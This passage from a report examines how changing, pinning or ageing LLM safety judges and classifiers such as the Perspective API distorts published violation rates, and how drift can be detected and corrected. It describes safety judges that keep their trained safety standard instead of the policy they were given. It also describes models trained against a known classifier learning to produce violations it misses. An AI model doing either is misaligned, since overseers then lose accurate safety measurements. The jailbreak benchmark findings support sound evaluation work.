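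Equal accuracy would not make the MiniMax releases interchangeable, because a violation rate also depends on which errors a judge makes. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 responses truly violate a policy. Judge C misses 20 of them and wrongly flags 10 acceptable responses, giving a violation rate of 4.0%. Judge D misses 5 and wrongly flags 25, giving a rate of 7.0%. Both make 30 errors, for an accuracy of 97%. Replacing C with D would raise the published rate by three quarters, but McNemar's test would find no difference in accuracy.

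Upgrades can also change a judge's biases. Yang and colleagues measured how much adding meaningless padding to answers swayed the judge's verdict. Their measure fell from 0.55 for the smallest Qwen3 model to about 0.13 for the MiniMax releases. If a safety judge has a similar weakness, replacing it could change the scores of long-winded models more than those of terse ones.

### Judges that keep their own safety standard

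Neither study scored safety, where a judge's training adds a complication. Developers train most general models to recognize and refuse harmful requests, so a judge already has a learned standard for what is unsafe before it receives the publisher's policy. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested how far 13 judges, including three models trained specifically for safety work, would depart from that standard when instructed to.

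One of their datasets has 779 items in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, with safety labels from professional annotators. The judges first classified the prompts under a standard policy covering five categories of harm, then under one of two altered policies. Under the first, any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. Under the second, which was stricter, any mention of the five categories was unsafe, even a request for help resources. The judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts under the altered policies, but on average they changed about 5%.

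The judges could follow unfamiliar rules in other settings. When a policy declared only ball sports unsafe, most judges applied it correctly. When Alloula and colleagues kept the altered safety policies but replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removed all mention of safety, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts as they had with the original wording. This suggests that the judges could apply the new rules but fell back on their training when the task was presented as one about safety. Removing the standard policy made almost no difference to accuracy, so an evaluator who checks a judge only against a conventional policy can't tell whether the judge uses the policy.

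In the earlier example of the fiction exemption, a judge that made only a third of the required changes would report a violation rate of about 1.7% instead of 1.2%. Replacing the judge can cause the opposite problem, because the new judge may apply a different standard learned in training even though the policy text stays the same. Judges also varied in how well they followed altered policies, regardless of their accuracy under the standard policy, so ordinary agreement with human labels won't identify the judge that follows instructions best. Alloula and colleagues mainly had judges rate users' prompts, although they report consistent results for responses. They did not compare successive versions of one judge.

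### How far safety judges disagree

Several studies hold a set of responses fixed and vary the judge, which is closer to what happens in a published series. Even changing the judge's prompt can have a large effect. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Xinran Zhang (2026) collected six models' responses to HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade them under 12 prompts that shared one definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of the variation came from the prompts' wording rather than deliberate differences in their structure. GPT-4.1's rate varied by only 2.1 percentage points.

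The safest and least safe models almost always kept their places, but the order in the middle was less stable. GLM-5 had a higher rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one prompt (7.9% versus 5.8%) but a lower rate under another (15.0% versus 16.8%). In a second experiment, which used three judge models, the rankings agreed less, with an average τ of 0.74 instead of 0.89. GLM-5 was the harshest of the three judges, but it had received all the prompts that also produced high rates from Claude, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the judge model from that of the prompt wording. The experiment also had no human labels, so it can't show which rate was closest to the truth.

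Work on jailbreaks shows similar disagreement. The usual metric is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as producing a harmful response. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of attacks spread over several turns, two recent safety judges gave success rates that differed by about 30% on two of the tested models. *PandaGuard* (2025) found only moderate agreement among model judges, even with identical prompts. A judge based mainly on refusal phrases gave much higher success rates than any of the model judges. *ShallowDefend* (2026) also found that judges' verdicts on individual responses were only moderately correlated.

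The difference between two judges often depends on what they are judging, which makes it harder to correct for than a constant difference. *MT-JailBench* (2026) rescored several attacks, counting a success only when three judges all confirmed it. This stricter rule lowered some success rates far more than others, especially for attacks that permissive judges had scored. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) compared common judges on four models derived from the same base model, Mistral 7B, and the gap between judges still varied by model. A developer that estimates the effect of a new judge on its old model may therefore get the wrong correction for its next model.

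Many of these studies lack human labels, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) has 6,642. Four safety judges were right little more than half the time on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. This understates their accuracy in ordinary use, because the sample contained only responses that another judge had already flagged, and so included few of the easy refusals that make up most of a normal test. But accuracy also varied with the attack and the evaluated model, which could reverse a ranking. One attack, Best-of-N, tries many slightly altered versions of a prompt, which gives the judge many chances to produce a false positive. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction for false positives.

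Some judge changes have small effects. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of how AI systems for robots understand and respond to risks, used two other models to rescore responses first judged by GPT-5. No accuracy figure changed by more than 1.5 points, and the only models that changed rank had been within 1.9 points of each other. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) regraded nine models' answers to cybersecurity questions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead of GPT-5.4. The two judges agreed on 99.6% of verdicts, and no model's score changed by more than 0.22 points.

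The most likely reason for the difference is that some scoring tasks require more interpretation than others. *EmbodiSafety* gave its judges reference answers and criteria for each field, and at least some of the cybersecurity tasks have a true-or-false or single-letter answer. Deciding whether a reply is harmful enough to count requires more interpretation. Zhang's HarmBench results fit this explanation. Rewording the prompt changed the harmful-response rate by up to 39.6 points for copyright requests, where people can reasonably disagree about a paraphrase, but by only 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests.

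Judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. On the Chinese safety benchmark in *Who Judges the Judges?*, seven judges all caught fewer violations when the harmful content was hidden in an acrostic, a text whose first letters spell out a message. If two of these judges missed the same responses, replacing one with the other might barely change the score.

### From proposal scores to violation rates

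The three kinds of change also apply to violation rates, although the figures from Zhang and Yang's experiment don't translate directly into them. For example, a judge might rate each response for harm and flag those above a threshold. If the ratings follow a normal distribution and the threshold flags 1% of responses, a judge 0.3 SD more lenient flags about 0.4%, and one 0.3 SD stricter flags about 2.1%. Real ratings won't follow a normal distribution exactly, but a shift that hardly matters for an average can still halve or double the rate of a rare event. Even the 0.4% disagreement between the two cybersecurity judges would be large for a metric like AILuminate's, whose top grade allows a violation rate of only 0.1%.

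A loss of resolution would be harder to notice in a safety metric than it was in the proposal scores. Giving 93% of proposals the same score is an obvious fault, but a safety judge is expected to call 99% of a well-behaved model's responses acceptable. If a new version of the judge stopped recognizing violations, the model would appear safer unless the publisher tested the judge on known violations.

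A reordering matters even when the judge gives only yes-or-no verdicts. A new judge could flag more harassment and fewer dangerous instructions yet report the same total, or it could be stricter with one developer's style of refusal than with another's. This is plausible because there is evidence that judges' errors depend on the evaluated model, but none of these safety studies tested it by running successive releases of one judge on the same responses, with human labels to show which verdicts had become more accurate. Zhang and Yang also did not test panels of judges or small trained classifiers, which some published safety metrics use. For those metrics, the size and direction of the change after an upgrade are unknown until the publisher measures them.

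## Keeping the judge fixed and detecting changes in it

A publisher that cannot predict how a new judge will change its scores can keep the old one. Evaluators call this pinning. They record an exact version of the judge and use only that version. How well pinning guarantees that the judge stays the same depends mostly on who controls the model.

### What pinning guarantees

The weakest way to record which judge was used is to give only a product name that points to the vendor's newest release. A publisher that uses such a name to score one model in March and its successor in September may have used two different judges, and its own logs won't show whether it did.

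A dated snapshot is better than an undated name because the vendor commits to keeping the same model under that name. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) reports that OpenAI offered dated identifiers in April and May 2026 but Anthropic and Google did not. An undated name may still refer to a fixed model, but users can't easily confirm this, so the study presents its agreement figures for the undated judges as measurements on particular dates.

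Even a dated snapshot runs on the vendor's hardware and software, and the vendor can withdraw the model. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of automated essay marking, lost a judge listed as sonnet-4 when its provider reclassified it as "legacy" and began refusing requests. To detect silent changes, the study had every judge score the same 12 essays at intervals, and all 12 requests to the withdrawn model failed. The judge had already marked the Portuguese essays, but the preregistered plan ruled out a substitute, so the study has no English results for it. A publisher of safety scores whose judge was withdrawn would have to end its series or change its judge.

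Downloaded weights give the strongest guarantee that the judge model stays fixed. The publisher can store a copy that no vendor can withdraw and identify it by a hash, a short code computed from the files that changes if the files change. But the weights are only one part of the judge configuration. For its open-weight judge, *Auditing and Repairing* also records the serving software, the graphics card, the limit on output length, a setting that turns off the model's reasoning, and a step that strips any leftover reasoning from the output. Changing one of these could change some verdicts without changing the hash.

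| What the publisher records | What stays fixed | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| A name that points to the newest release | The vendor and the product line | The model, whenever the vendor updates it |
| A dated snapshot on the vendor's servers | The model, if the vendor keeps its word | How the vendor runs the model, and whether it stays available |
| Downloaded weights with a hash | The model | The software that runs it, the prompt, the settings and the parser |

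Pinning the judge also helps little if people who rerun the benchmark use a different one. *JudgeArena* (2026), a framework for running judge-scored benchmarks, lists the original judge of each benchmark it includes. Arena-Hard v2.0, which compares chatbots' answers, has GPT-4.1 as the default judge in its configuration file, but its official leaderboard uses Gemini 2.5. Anyone who runs the benchmark unchanged therefore gets scores from a different judge than the leaderboard's.

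### The Perspective API

The best-documented case of an unpinned judge is Perspective API, which predates the current generation of model judges. This free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has scored the toxicity of text from 0 to 1 since 2017. It became the standard tool for measuring toxicity in language models, and *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 61 papers that used it for this purpose. Jigsaw retrained the classifier from time to time, but kept no changelog and did not let users select an earlier version. It announced some updates in an online group, but warned that it could not announce all of them.

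Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by sending old text through the service again. They used RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings for testing whether a model continues them with toxic text. The set came with Perspective scores from before September 2020. When they rescored it in February 2023, the number of toxic prompts (those scoring above 0.5) had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (their text gives 49%). About 10,000 prompts had gone from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 had gone the other way.

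Some of these changes were clearly improvements. The earlier version scored the words "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" at 0.84, and the later one scored them at 0.11. The score for a prompt about an Indonesian football club fell from 0.87 to 0.01. But a researcher comparing a model scored in 2020 with one scored in 2023 would have seen a drop in toxicity partly because the classifier had improved.

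The second test concerned HELM, a benchmark suite from Stanford that adds new models over time. HELM scored each model's output when the model was added and kept that score. In April 2023, when the suite was about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of all 37 models. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, and 24 changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved the most, from 35th place to 23rd, because its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. The scores of recently added models did not change, so part of the ranking had depended on when each model was added. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark that also adds models over time, avoids this by using a single panel of judges for all results in a given version of its leaderboard.

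Research on reducing toxicity had the same problem. The paper on the UDDIA method compared new scores for UDDIA with baseline scores copied from an earlier paper. Rescoring only months after publication lowered UDDIA's expected maximum toxicity (the worst score among 25 continuations of each prompt, averaged across prompts) from 33.2% to 23.6%. The other methods' scores changed by different amounts, and UDDIA compared less favorably with them than it had in the paper.

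Perspective also affected the results through the test set, because it labeled the prompts as toxic or non-toxic and RealToxicityPrompts reports separate figures for each group. Rescoring only the models' continuations and keeping the prompts' 2020 labels made models look less toxic than rescoring both. A likely reason is that the old "toxic" group contained thousands of harmless prompts, such as the one about arthropods.

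A pinned version would not have made all of these studies comparable either. HELM and RealToxicityPrompts both used Perspective, but HELM took the score of the first passage that the service picked out, while RealToxicityPrompts took the score for the whole text. HELM also generated 5 continuations per prompt instead of 25, which lowers the expected maximum score.

Pozzobon and colleagues advised benchmarks like HELM to keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If the control scores change, the benchmark should rescore all earlier models, and mark or remove any that it can't rescore.

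That advice will soon be impossible to follow with Perspective. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool. As of October 2026, researchers can still score text with Perspective, but RealToxicityPrompts and HELM's toxicity test will lose their judge when it shuts down. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these to study how the classifier behaved, but not to score a new model's output.

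### Telling a changed judge from a changed system

A publisher that can't pin its judge to one version, or doesn't trust that the pinned version stays the same, has to watch for changes. Scores may fall because the evaluated system got worse or because the judge became stricter. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes a way to tell the two apart. The method is for companies that run a judge continuously on a product's output, but most of it also applies to a series of published scores.

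To detect changes in the judge, the pipeline uses an anchor set of up to 200 outputs that people have already labelled. At regular intervals, for example after every fifth item of normal output, it picks one anchor at random and has the current judge score it again. The anchor texts and their human labels never change, so a decline in the product cannot affect these scores.

The next step is to compare the judge with the human labels. With all scores on a scale from 0 to 1, Li computes

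gap = (judge's score − human label + 1) / 2

The gap is 0.5 when the judge and the human raters agree, and lower when the judge is stricter. Before monitoring starts, the original judge scores every anchor, and the average gap becomes the baseline. The judge doesn't have to be accurate, because only a departure from the baseline counts as evidence of a change. For example, if the judge has always scored 0.1 below the human raters, the baseline is 0.45.

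Li accumulates this evidence as if it were a gambler's winnings. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the judge has become stricter. Each anchor multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ × (baseline − gap)

where λ is the size of the bet, which may depend only on earlier anchors. A second gambler, with the sign reversed, bets that the judge has become more lenient. Suppose that the baseline is 0.5, λ is 1, and the judge begins to score every anchor 0.1 lower than before. Every gap is then 0.45, each anchor multiplies the first gambler's wealth by 1.05, and the wealth passes 100 after 95 anchors. If the judge has not changed, the gaps vary around the baseline and the bets are fair, so the expected wealth stays at 1.

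A gambler who starts with 1, plays a fair game and cannot go into debt has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, no matter how long the game lasts or how often anyone checks the balance. This result is called Ville's inequality. For one of Li's datasets, which has five quality ratings, the pipeline tracks ten such balances, two for each rating. It raises an alarm when any of them reaches 100, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm about the judge is at most 10%.

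An ordinary significance test gives no such protection, because its 5% error rate applies to a single test planned in advance. After every new anchor, Li reran a z-test comparing recent gaps with the baseline. It raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed, compared with 3% for the betting method. Li describes the repeated z-test as the usual industry practice. Testing the judge less often reduces the problem but does not remove it. Twelve independent monthly tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

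The last step is to decide what caused an alarm. A separate monitor raises an alarm if the product's own scores fall. A stricter judge also lowers those scores, and the product alarm may come before the anchor alarm. Li therefore adds a waiting period, called the guard window. If the anchor alarm comes first, or follows the product alarm within the window, the verdict is that the judge changed. If the window ends without an anchor alarm, the verdict is that the system changed.

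### How well Li's method worked

Li tested the method on 1,498 AI assistant responses that people had rated on five qualities, and on 1,498 summaries rated on four. Each run was a stream of 1,200 items with a change after the first 300, and Li repeated each condition 60 times.

The first change replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge. Li calls this a silent version bump, although it is also a switch to a different type of model. On the assistant responses, the new judge raised the average score on four of the five qualities by between 0.02 and 0.07. With 200 anchors the method detected this in all 60 runs, but with fewer anchors it usually missed it or took its chances:

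| Anchors | One anchor scored after every | Detected, assistant responses | Detected, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 items | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| 150 | 8 items | 37 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
| 200 | 5 items | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

In the 60 successful runs, the median delay was 498 items, or about 100 anchor scorings. The method never attributed this change to the system, but such an error was unlikely anyway because the product monitor checks only for falling scores and a more lenient judge mostly raises them.

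The second change, a harder test, kept the same model but gave it a stricter prompt, which lowered the average score on four of the five qualities by 0.04 to 0.15. On the assistant responses, Li's method correctly attributed the change in scores to the judge in 110 of 120 runs with a guard window of 300 items, and in 91 with a window of 50. On the summaries, where the stricter prompt had a larger effect, the method was correct in all 120 runs with the longer window (the abstract reports 240 out of 240, but the results cover 120 runs).

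The product had also got worse in half of those 120 runs, and Li still counts "judge" as the correct verdict for them. On the assistant responses, 53 of the 110 successes were runs of this kind. A "judge" verdict therefore means that the product's scores are unreliable until someone has dealt with the judge, and that the product may also have got worse.

With too few anchors, the method can also reach a wrong verdict rather than none. Li artificially lowered the judge's scores by 0.25 and used 50 anchors, one after every 20 items, with the short window. In 48 of the 60 runs in which only the judge had changed, the product monitor signalled a change long before the anchors did, and the method wrongly attributed the change to the system. A company acting on that verdict might have withdrawn a good release.

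### Changes that anchors can miss

Ville's inequality limits false alarms, but it does not guarantee that the method will detect a real change. An anchor alarm is good evidence that the judge changed, but a change on material unlike the anchors may not trigger one. Li averages over all topics, so a judge that became stricter only about computer code might barely affect the result. The experiment by Zhang and Yang showed that the shift on the anchors can differ a good deal from the shift on other material.

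A violation rate is harder to monitor than ratings on a scale, such as Li's. Suppose an update reverses the judge's verdict on 1% of responses. If the anchors are a random sample of responses, there is a 61% chance that none of the verdicts on 50 anchors changes. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 anchors, or about 3,000 if the update reverses only 0.1% of verdicts. The 12 essays in *LLM Judges as Raters* were enough to reveal that a judge had disappeared, but an update that changed one score in ten would have left all 12 scores unchanged 28% of the time.

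A small anchor set is more likely to reveal a change in the judge if the publisher chooses responses for that purpose, such as known violations and acceptable responses that are nearly violations. A random sample of 200 responses from a well-behaved model would contain only about two violations. However, the size of the change on the chosen responses is a poor guide to its effect on the published rate.

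The human labels can become outdated too. If a company tightens its harassment policy, a judge that applies the new policy correctly will disagree with anchors labelled under the old one. The method will correctly detect that the judge has changed, but the anchors need new labels before they can be used to check whether the judge is right. Li recommends relabelling them from time to time, which also requires a new baseline.

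### How a fixed judge ages

Pinning keeps the judge the same while the material it judges changes. Hartmann and colleagues accept that Jigsaw had good reason to retrain Perspective, because slurs and coded language change over time. A classifier frozen in 2017 would have scored the same text the same way every year but missed more and more of the new abuse.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured a similar effect with newer language models. Their judges saw one correct and one incorrect answer to a question, both written by the same model, and had to choose the better one. Older, weaker models wrote one set of answers, and newer, stronger models wrote another set for the same questions. Singh and colleagues trained one version of each judge on the older answers and one on the newer, then tested both on questions that neither had seen. A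 judge scored a point only if it chose correctly with the answers in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

The table shows the results on difficult mathematics problems for their largest judge, based on Mistral-Small-24B, with the training method that worked best.

| Version of the judge | Accuracy on older models' answers | Accuracy on newer models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| No special training | 40.8% | 38.0% |
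| Trained on older answers | 71.4% | 65.2% |
| Trained on newer answers | 68.5% | 71.1% |

The judge trained on older answers lost 6.2 points of accuracy when it scored newer ones. Every judge that Singh and colleagues trained on older answers lost accuracy on newer ones, whatever the model and training method, although some lost less than a point. The losses were smaller, at most 1.8 points, on a second set of questions that tested general knowledge.

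Part of the loss comes from the difficulty of the newer answers rather than the judge's age, since the judge without special training also did 2.8 points worse on them. Comparing the two trained judges on the same newer answers is a fairer measure of ageing, and the one with up-to-date training did 5.9 points better. Across all the judges, newer training data added 0.3 to 7.6 points in mathematics and 1.3 to 4.4 points in general knowledge.

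Unfamiliar questions also lowered the judge's accuracy. Trained on older answers, it scored 76.9% on new answers to questions from its training data and 71.4% on answers to new questions. If a publisher replaces its test prompts every year, perhaps to stop developers from training on them, its judge may therefore become less accurate even if the evaluated models stay the same.

These judges assessed the correctness of answers, not their safety, so the figures don't apply to violation rates. But a safety judge could easily have the same weakness if newer models break a policy in less obvious ways. Judge A from the earlier examples has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%, so for a model that violates the policy in 2% of its responses, the reported rate is 3.76%. If the next model violates the policy in 2.5% of its responses, but so subtly that the judge detects only 60% of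 the violations, the reported rate falls to 3.45%, even though the judge has not changed.

Anchors can't reveal this problem because they are old outputs, and an unchanged judge will score them as before. To find out whether the judge still works, the publisher must have people label some of the newest model's responses each time. This is expensive for a rare violation. If 1% of responses break the policy, 1,000 labelled responses will contain about ten violations, and a judge with a true sensitivity of 90% could easily catch only eight of them or all ten.

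Retraining the judge restores its accuracy, but the judge is then no longer the pinned version. The retrained judge may also do worse on old material, as the one in the table did by 2.9 points on the older models' answers. Singh and colleagues found that most such losses were small and that some retrained judges improved, so they consider a retrained judge a good replacement for an old one. That conclusion is reasonable for someone who wants accurate verdicts on new models, but less reassuring for someone who publishes a trend, because a 3-point change in accuracy could be larger than the difference between two successive models' violation rates.

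### Training towards a known judge

The longer a judge stays in use, the more chances developers have to adapt their models to it, whether or not they intend to cheat. If a developer uses the same classifier to filter a model's responses and to calculate its published violation rate, that rate will be too low. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 responses break a policy, and the developer blocks the 18 that the classifier detects. The classifier will then find no violations among the remaining responses, apart from any false alarms, because it cannot detect the two that are left. Training a model to avoid the classifier's flags could be worse, because the model might learn to produce more violations that the classifier misses.

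Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used Perspective to remove toxic text from training data and 61 that used it to evaluate models. They argue that using the same classifier for both purposes rewarded its errors instead of exposing them. In an early evaluation by Jigsaw, for example, Perspective gave the sentence "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. A developer that filtered its training data with such a classifier would have removed harmless sentences about gay people, and the classifier would then have given the resulting model a good score for avoiding the subject.

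How quickly a known judge loses its value is less clear. Zhang and Yang tested whether six rounds of revising research proposals against one judge would raise that judge's scores in particular, and found no moderate or large effect. However, they do not extend the result to systems that carry information between rounds. Six rounds of revision also apply much less pressure than a training run that uses many thousands of the judge's verdicts.

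MLCommons keeps its judge confidential for this reason. Confidentiality protects a benchmark run by an outside organization, but it makes the verdicts harder for others to check. It doesn't protect the safety scores a developer publishes for its own models, because the developer already has the judge. Such a developer can use one judge in training and reserve another for the published scores, but the separation is incomplete if the two judges share training data or a base model, since they may then miss the same violations. A more direct check is for people to read a sample of the responses that the published judge did not flag, because those responses include any violations that training has shifted into forms the judge fails to detect.

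## Making old and new scores comparable

Most publishers will eventually have to replace a judge, because the vendor withdraws it or because it misses too many violations in newer models' responses. The replacement can cause a break in series, a point where the method changes so much that the values before and after it are not directly comparable. Official statisticians face the same problem with revisions of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the system of codes for causes of death. *Estimates of Selected Comparability Ratios Based on Dual Coding* (1980), a report from the US National Center for Health Statistics, notes that each of the roughly ten-yearly revisions since 1900 had "produced some break" in the statistics.

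A publisher can respond to a break in four ways, and what it kept largely determines which of them are possible.

| Response | What the publisher must have kept | What it can then claim |
|---|---|---|
| Rescore old outputs with the new judge | The stored outputs, with everything else the judge reads | How all the models compare according to the new judge |
| Run both judges for an overlap period | A working copy of the old judge | How far the two judges differ on the outputs from that period |
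| Link old scores to the new scale by a formula | Outputs that both judges scored, or human labels for each judge's verdicts | Estimates of the old scores on the new scale, provided that the judges make errors at the same rates on the older outputs |
| Declare the break and restart | A record of when and how the judge changed | Comparisons within each series, but none across the break |

### Rescoring stored outputs

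In the example of judges A and B, the developer scored its first model with A and the successor with B. It published violation rates of 2.88% and 2.39%, although the true rate had doubled from 1% to 2%. If the developer kept the first model's responses, it can rescore them with B and get 1.45%. The measured rate then rises from 1.45% to 2.39%, which is the right direction, although B's false positives make the increase look smaller than a doubling.

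Rescoring old responses with a new judge requires the responses and any other input the judge uses, which may include the prompt, earlier turns of the conversation or a reference answer. A developer that kept only the old judge's verdicts can't rescore the responses.

Rescoring doesn't require access to the old model, which may no longer be available. *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time*, a guide to the Inspect Evals collection of tests, describes two alternatives that do require running models. Older models can be run on the new version of a test, or new models on the old version. In the guide's example, which uses made-up scores, GPT-4o gets 0.909 on version 3 of a test and GPT-5 gets 0.955 on version 4, which allows more time for each task. The 4.6-point gap shrinks to 3.5 points when both models are run on version 4, and to 3.1 when both are run on version 3.

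If the test itself has changed, as it did there, the models have to run again because they might answer the new version differently. When only the judge has changed, rescoring the stored outputs takes less compute and is more precise, because any change in the old score then comes from the judge. A new run would add random variation from the new outputs (the standard errors in the example are between 4 and 7 points).

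The new judge must also be accurate on the old outputs, but some of the judges that Singh and colleagues trained on newer answers did worse on older ones. Having people label a sample of the old outputs would reveal any large loss of accuracy.

### Recalculating US inflation

The US consumer price index shows what a publisher can do when it can't rescore its old data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has improved its methods several times since 1978 but does not adjust the historical index to match. Stewart and Reed (1999) note in *Consumer Price Index research series using current methods, 1978–98* that Social Security payments and federal pensions rise with this index.

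Researchers wanted a consistent series, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics also publishes a separate index that estimates what inflation would have been if the Bureau had used its current methods since 1978. According to its *R-CPI-U-RS Homepage*, the two indexes differ substantially before 1999, mainly because of two changes. In 1983, the Bureau began to measure homeowners' housing costs by what their homes would rent for, and in 1999 it changed the formula for averaging prices. After 2001, the two indexes have very similar monthly changes.

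Stewart and Reed found that the newer methods would have shown lower inflation since 1978. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index Research Series Using Current Methods (CPI-U-RS)* sets December 1977 at 100 and averages 114.4 for 1979 and 127.1 for 1980, an increase of 11.1%.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates adjustments to its old figures rather than strictly rescoring them. It bases most of these adjustments on research covering a short period, which it extrapolates to a longer one, so it warns that their size is uncertain. It also leaves out some improvements because it had no systematic way to estimate their effect in past years. A safety publisher that kept its outputs can do better by running the new judge on exactly the material that the old judge scored. A publisher that kept only the published percentages is worse off than the Bureau because it has little from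 which to estimate an adjustment.

### Running both systems on the same material

In an overlap period, the old and new judges score the same new outputs. The publisher doesn't need any old outputs, but it has to start the overlap before the vendor withdraws the old judge.

Health statisticians did something similar when the United States moved from the ninth revision of the ICD to the tenth in 1999. The new revision had about 8,000 categories, up from about 5,000, and changed some of the rules for choosing a single underlying cause when a death certificate lists several conditions. Pneumonia, for example, became much less likely to count as the underlying cause, because the new rules treat it as a consequence of many more conditions.

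To measure the effect, Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, used death certificates from 1996 that already had ICD-9 codes. They coded 1,852,671 of them, 80% of that year's deaths, again under ICD-10. For each cause they then calculated

comparability ratio = deaths under ICD-10 / deaths under ICD-9

Reclassifying the same deaths raised the number attributed to septicemia, a blood infection, from 17,791 to 21,258, a ratio of 1.1949. It lowered the number attributed to viral hepatitis from 1,346 to 1,123, a ratio of 0.8343. The ratio for heart disease was 0.9858, a small percentage change that still moved a net 8,841 deaths to other causes.

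To compare 1998 with 1999, the CDC, the US public health agency, multiplies the 1998 death rate by the ratio. If septicemia had killed 10 people per 100,000 in 1998, the comparable figure would be 11.9, so a 1999 rate of 11.9 would mean no change.

Anderson and colleagues recommend using the ratios "with prudence", and their reasons also apply to judges. A ratio of exactly 1 may mean only that as many deaths were moved into a category as out of it. Similarly, two judges can produce the same violation rate while flagging different responses.

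The ratio should also measure only one change at a time. The health statisticians introduced a new list of causes for their tables along with ICD-10. The old list combined accidents with the adverse effects of medical care, but the new one counted accidents separately. Dividing a figure from one list by a figure from the other would have mixed the effect of the new codes with the effect of the new list, so Anderson and colleagues worked out which ICD-9 codes belonged to each cause on the new list. A publisher that rewrites its policy and replaces its judge in the same month can avoid the same problem by having both judges apply the same policy during the overlap.

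The missing 20% of certificates were not a random sample. The coding software rejected more than 450,000 records, many of them because they mentioned rare causes, maternal deaths or complications of surgery, and staff coded only 13,703 of these by hand in time. Anderson and colleagues therefore gave no ratio for causes that their data covered poorly. When two judges score the same responses, the missing cases might be those on which one judge refused to give a verdict, and these could easily include unusually many violations.

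The CDC warns that the ratios may not suit particular age groups, races or sexes, because these groups die of different mixes of causes. The equivalent mistake with judges would be to estimate a ratio on one model's outputs and apply it to another model's scores.

### Why one conversion factor fails

Judges A and B show how large that mistake can be. B's reported rate is 0.50 times A's when the true violation rate is 1%, 0.64 times when it is 2%, and 0.92 times when it is 10%. Suppose the developer estimates a ratio of 0.50 on its first model, then multiplies A's reported rate for the successor, 3.76%, by that ratio. The result is about 1.9%, but B would report 2.39%.

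The ratio changes because false positives make up most of what the judges flag when violations are rare. When the true rate is near zero, the ratio approaches the ratio of the false-positive rates, 0.5/2, or 0.25. As violations become common, it approaches the ratio of the sensitivities, 95/90, or about 1.06.

Subtracting a constant works better at low rates. B's score is 1.44 points lower than A's at a true rate of 1%, 1.37 points lower at 2%, but only 0.85 points lower at 10%.

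The exact conversion is a straight line, which combines a multiplication and a subtraction. In percentage points, A reports 2 + 0.88 × true rate and B reports 0.5 + 0.945 × true rate. Eliminating the true rate gives

B's rate = 1.074 × A's rate − 1.648

This formula converts 2.88% to 1.45% and 3.76% to 2.39%. The developer can estimate the line without human labels if both judges score at least two models with clearly different violation rates. If two models have true rates of 1% and 2%, and chance raises B's result for the second by 0.2 percentage points, the estimated slope becomes 1.30 instead of 1.07. For a model with a true rate of 10%, the formula would then predict that B reports 11.8%, when B would actually report 9.95%.

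### Correcting each score for its judge's errors

With human labels, the developer can estimate the true rate directly instead of converting one judge's score into another's. Rearranged, the earlier equation for the reported rate is

reported rate = false-positive rate + (sensitivity − false-positive rate) × true rate

Subtracting the false-positive rate from both sides and dividing by the term in brackets gives the correction:

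true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

As shown earlier, this correction turns judge A's 2.88% for the first model into 1%. For the successor, scored by judge B, it gives (2.39 − 0.5) / (95 − 0.5), or 2%. The corrected series shows the doubling even though the two judges never scored the same output. But the developer needs labelled examples with verdicts from each judge. If judge A is no longer available, the developer needs to have kept A's verdict on each response, so that people can label some of those responses now.

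In practice, the developer has to estimate both error rates from a limited number of labels, which makes the corrected rate less certain. Lee and colleagues give a formula for this uncertainty. Writing r for the reported rate, t for the true rate, s for sensitivity and f for the false-positive rate, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[ r(1 − r)/n + (1 − t)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + t² × s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − f)²

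Here n is the number of responses the judge scored, m₀ is the number of acceptable responses that people labelled, and m₁ is the number of violating responses they labelled. The three terms in square brackets come from the limited number of test responses, the estimate of the false-positive rate and the estimate of sensitivity. Dividing by (s − f)² enlarges all three, especially when the judge barely distinguishes violating responses from acceptable ones.

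For judge A, 10,000 test responses and a true rate of 1%, the formula gives these margins of error at the 95% level:

| Labelled acceptable responses | Labelled violations | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates known exactly | Error rates known exactly | 1% ± 0.4 points |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% ± 0.5 points |
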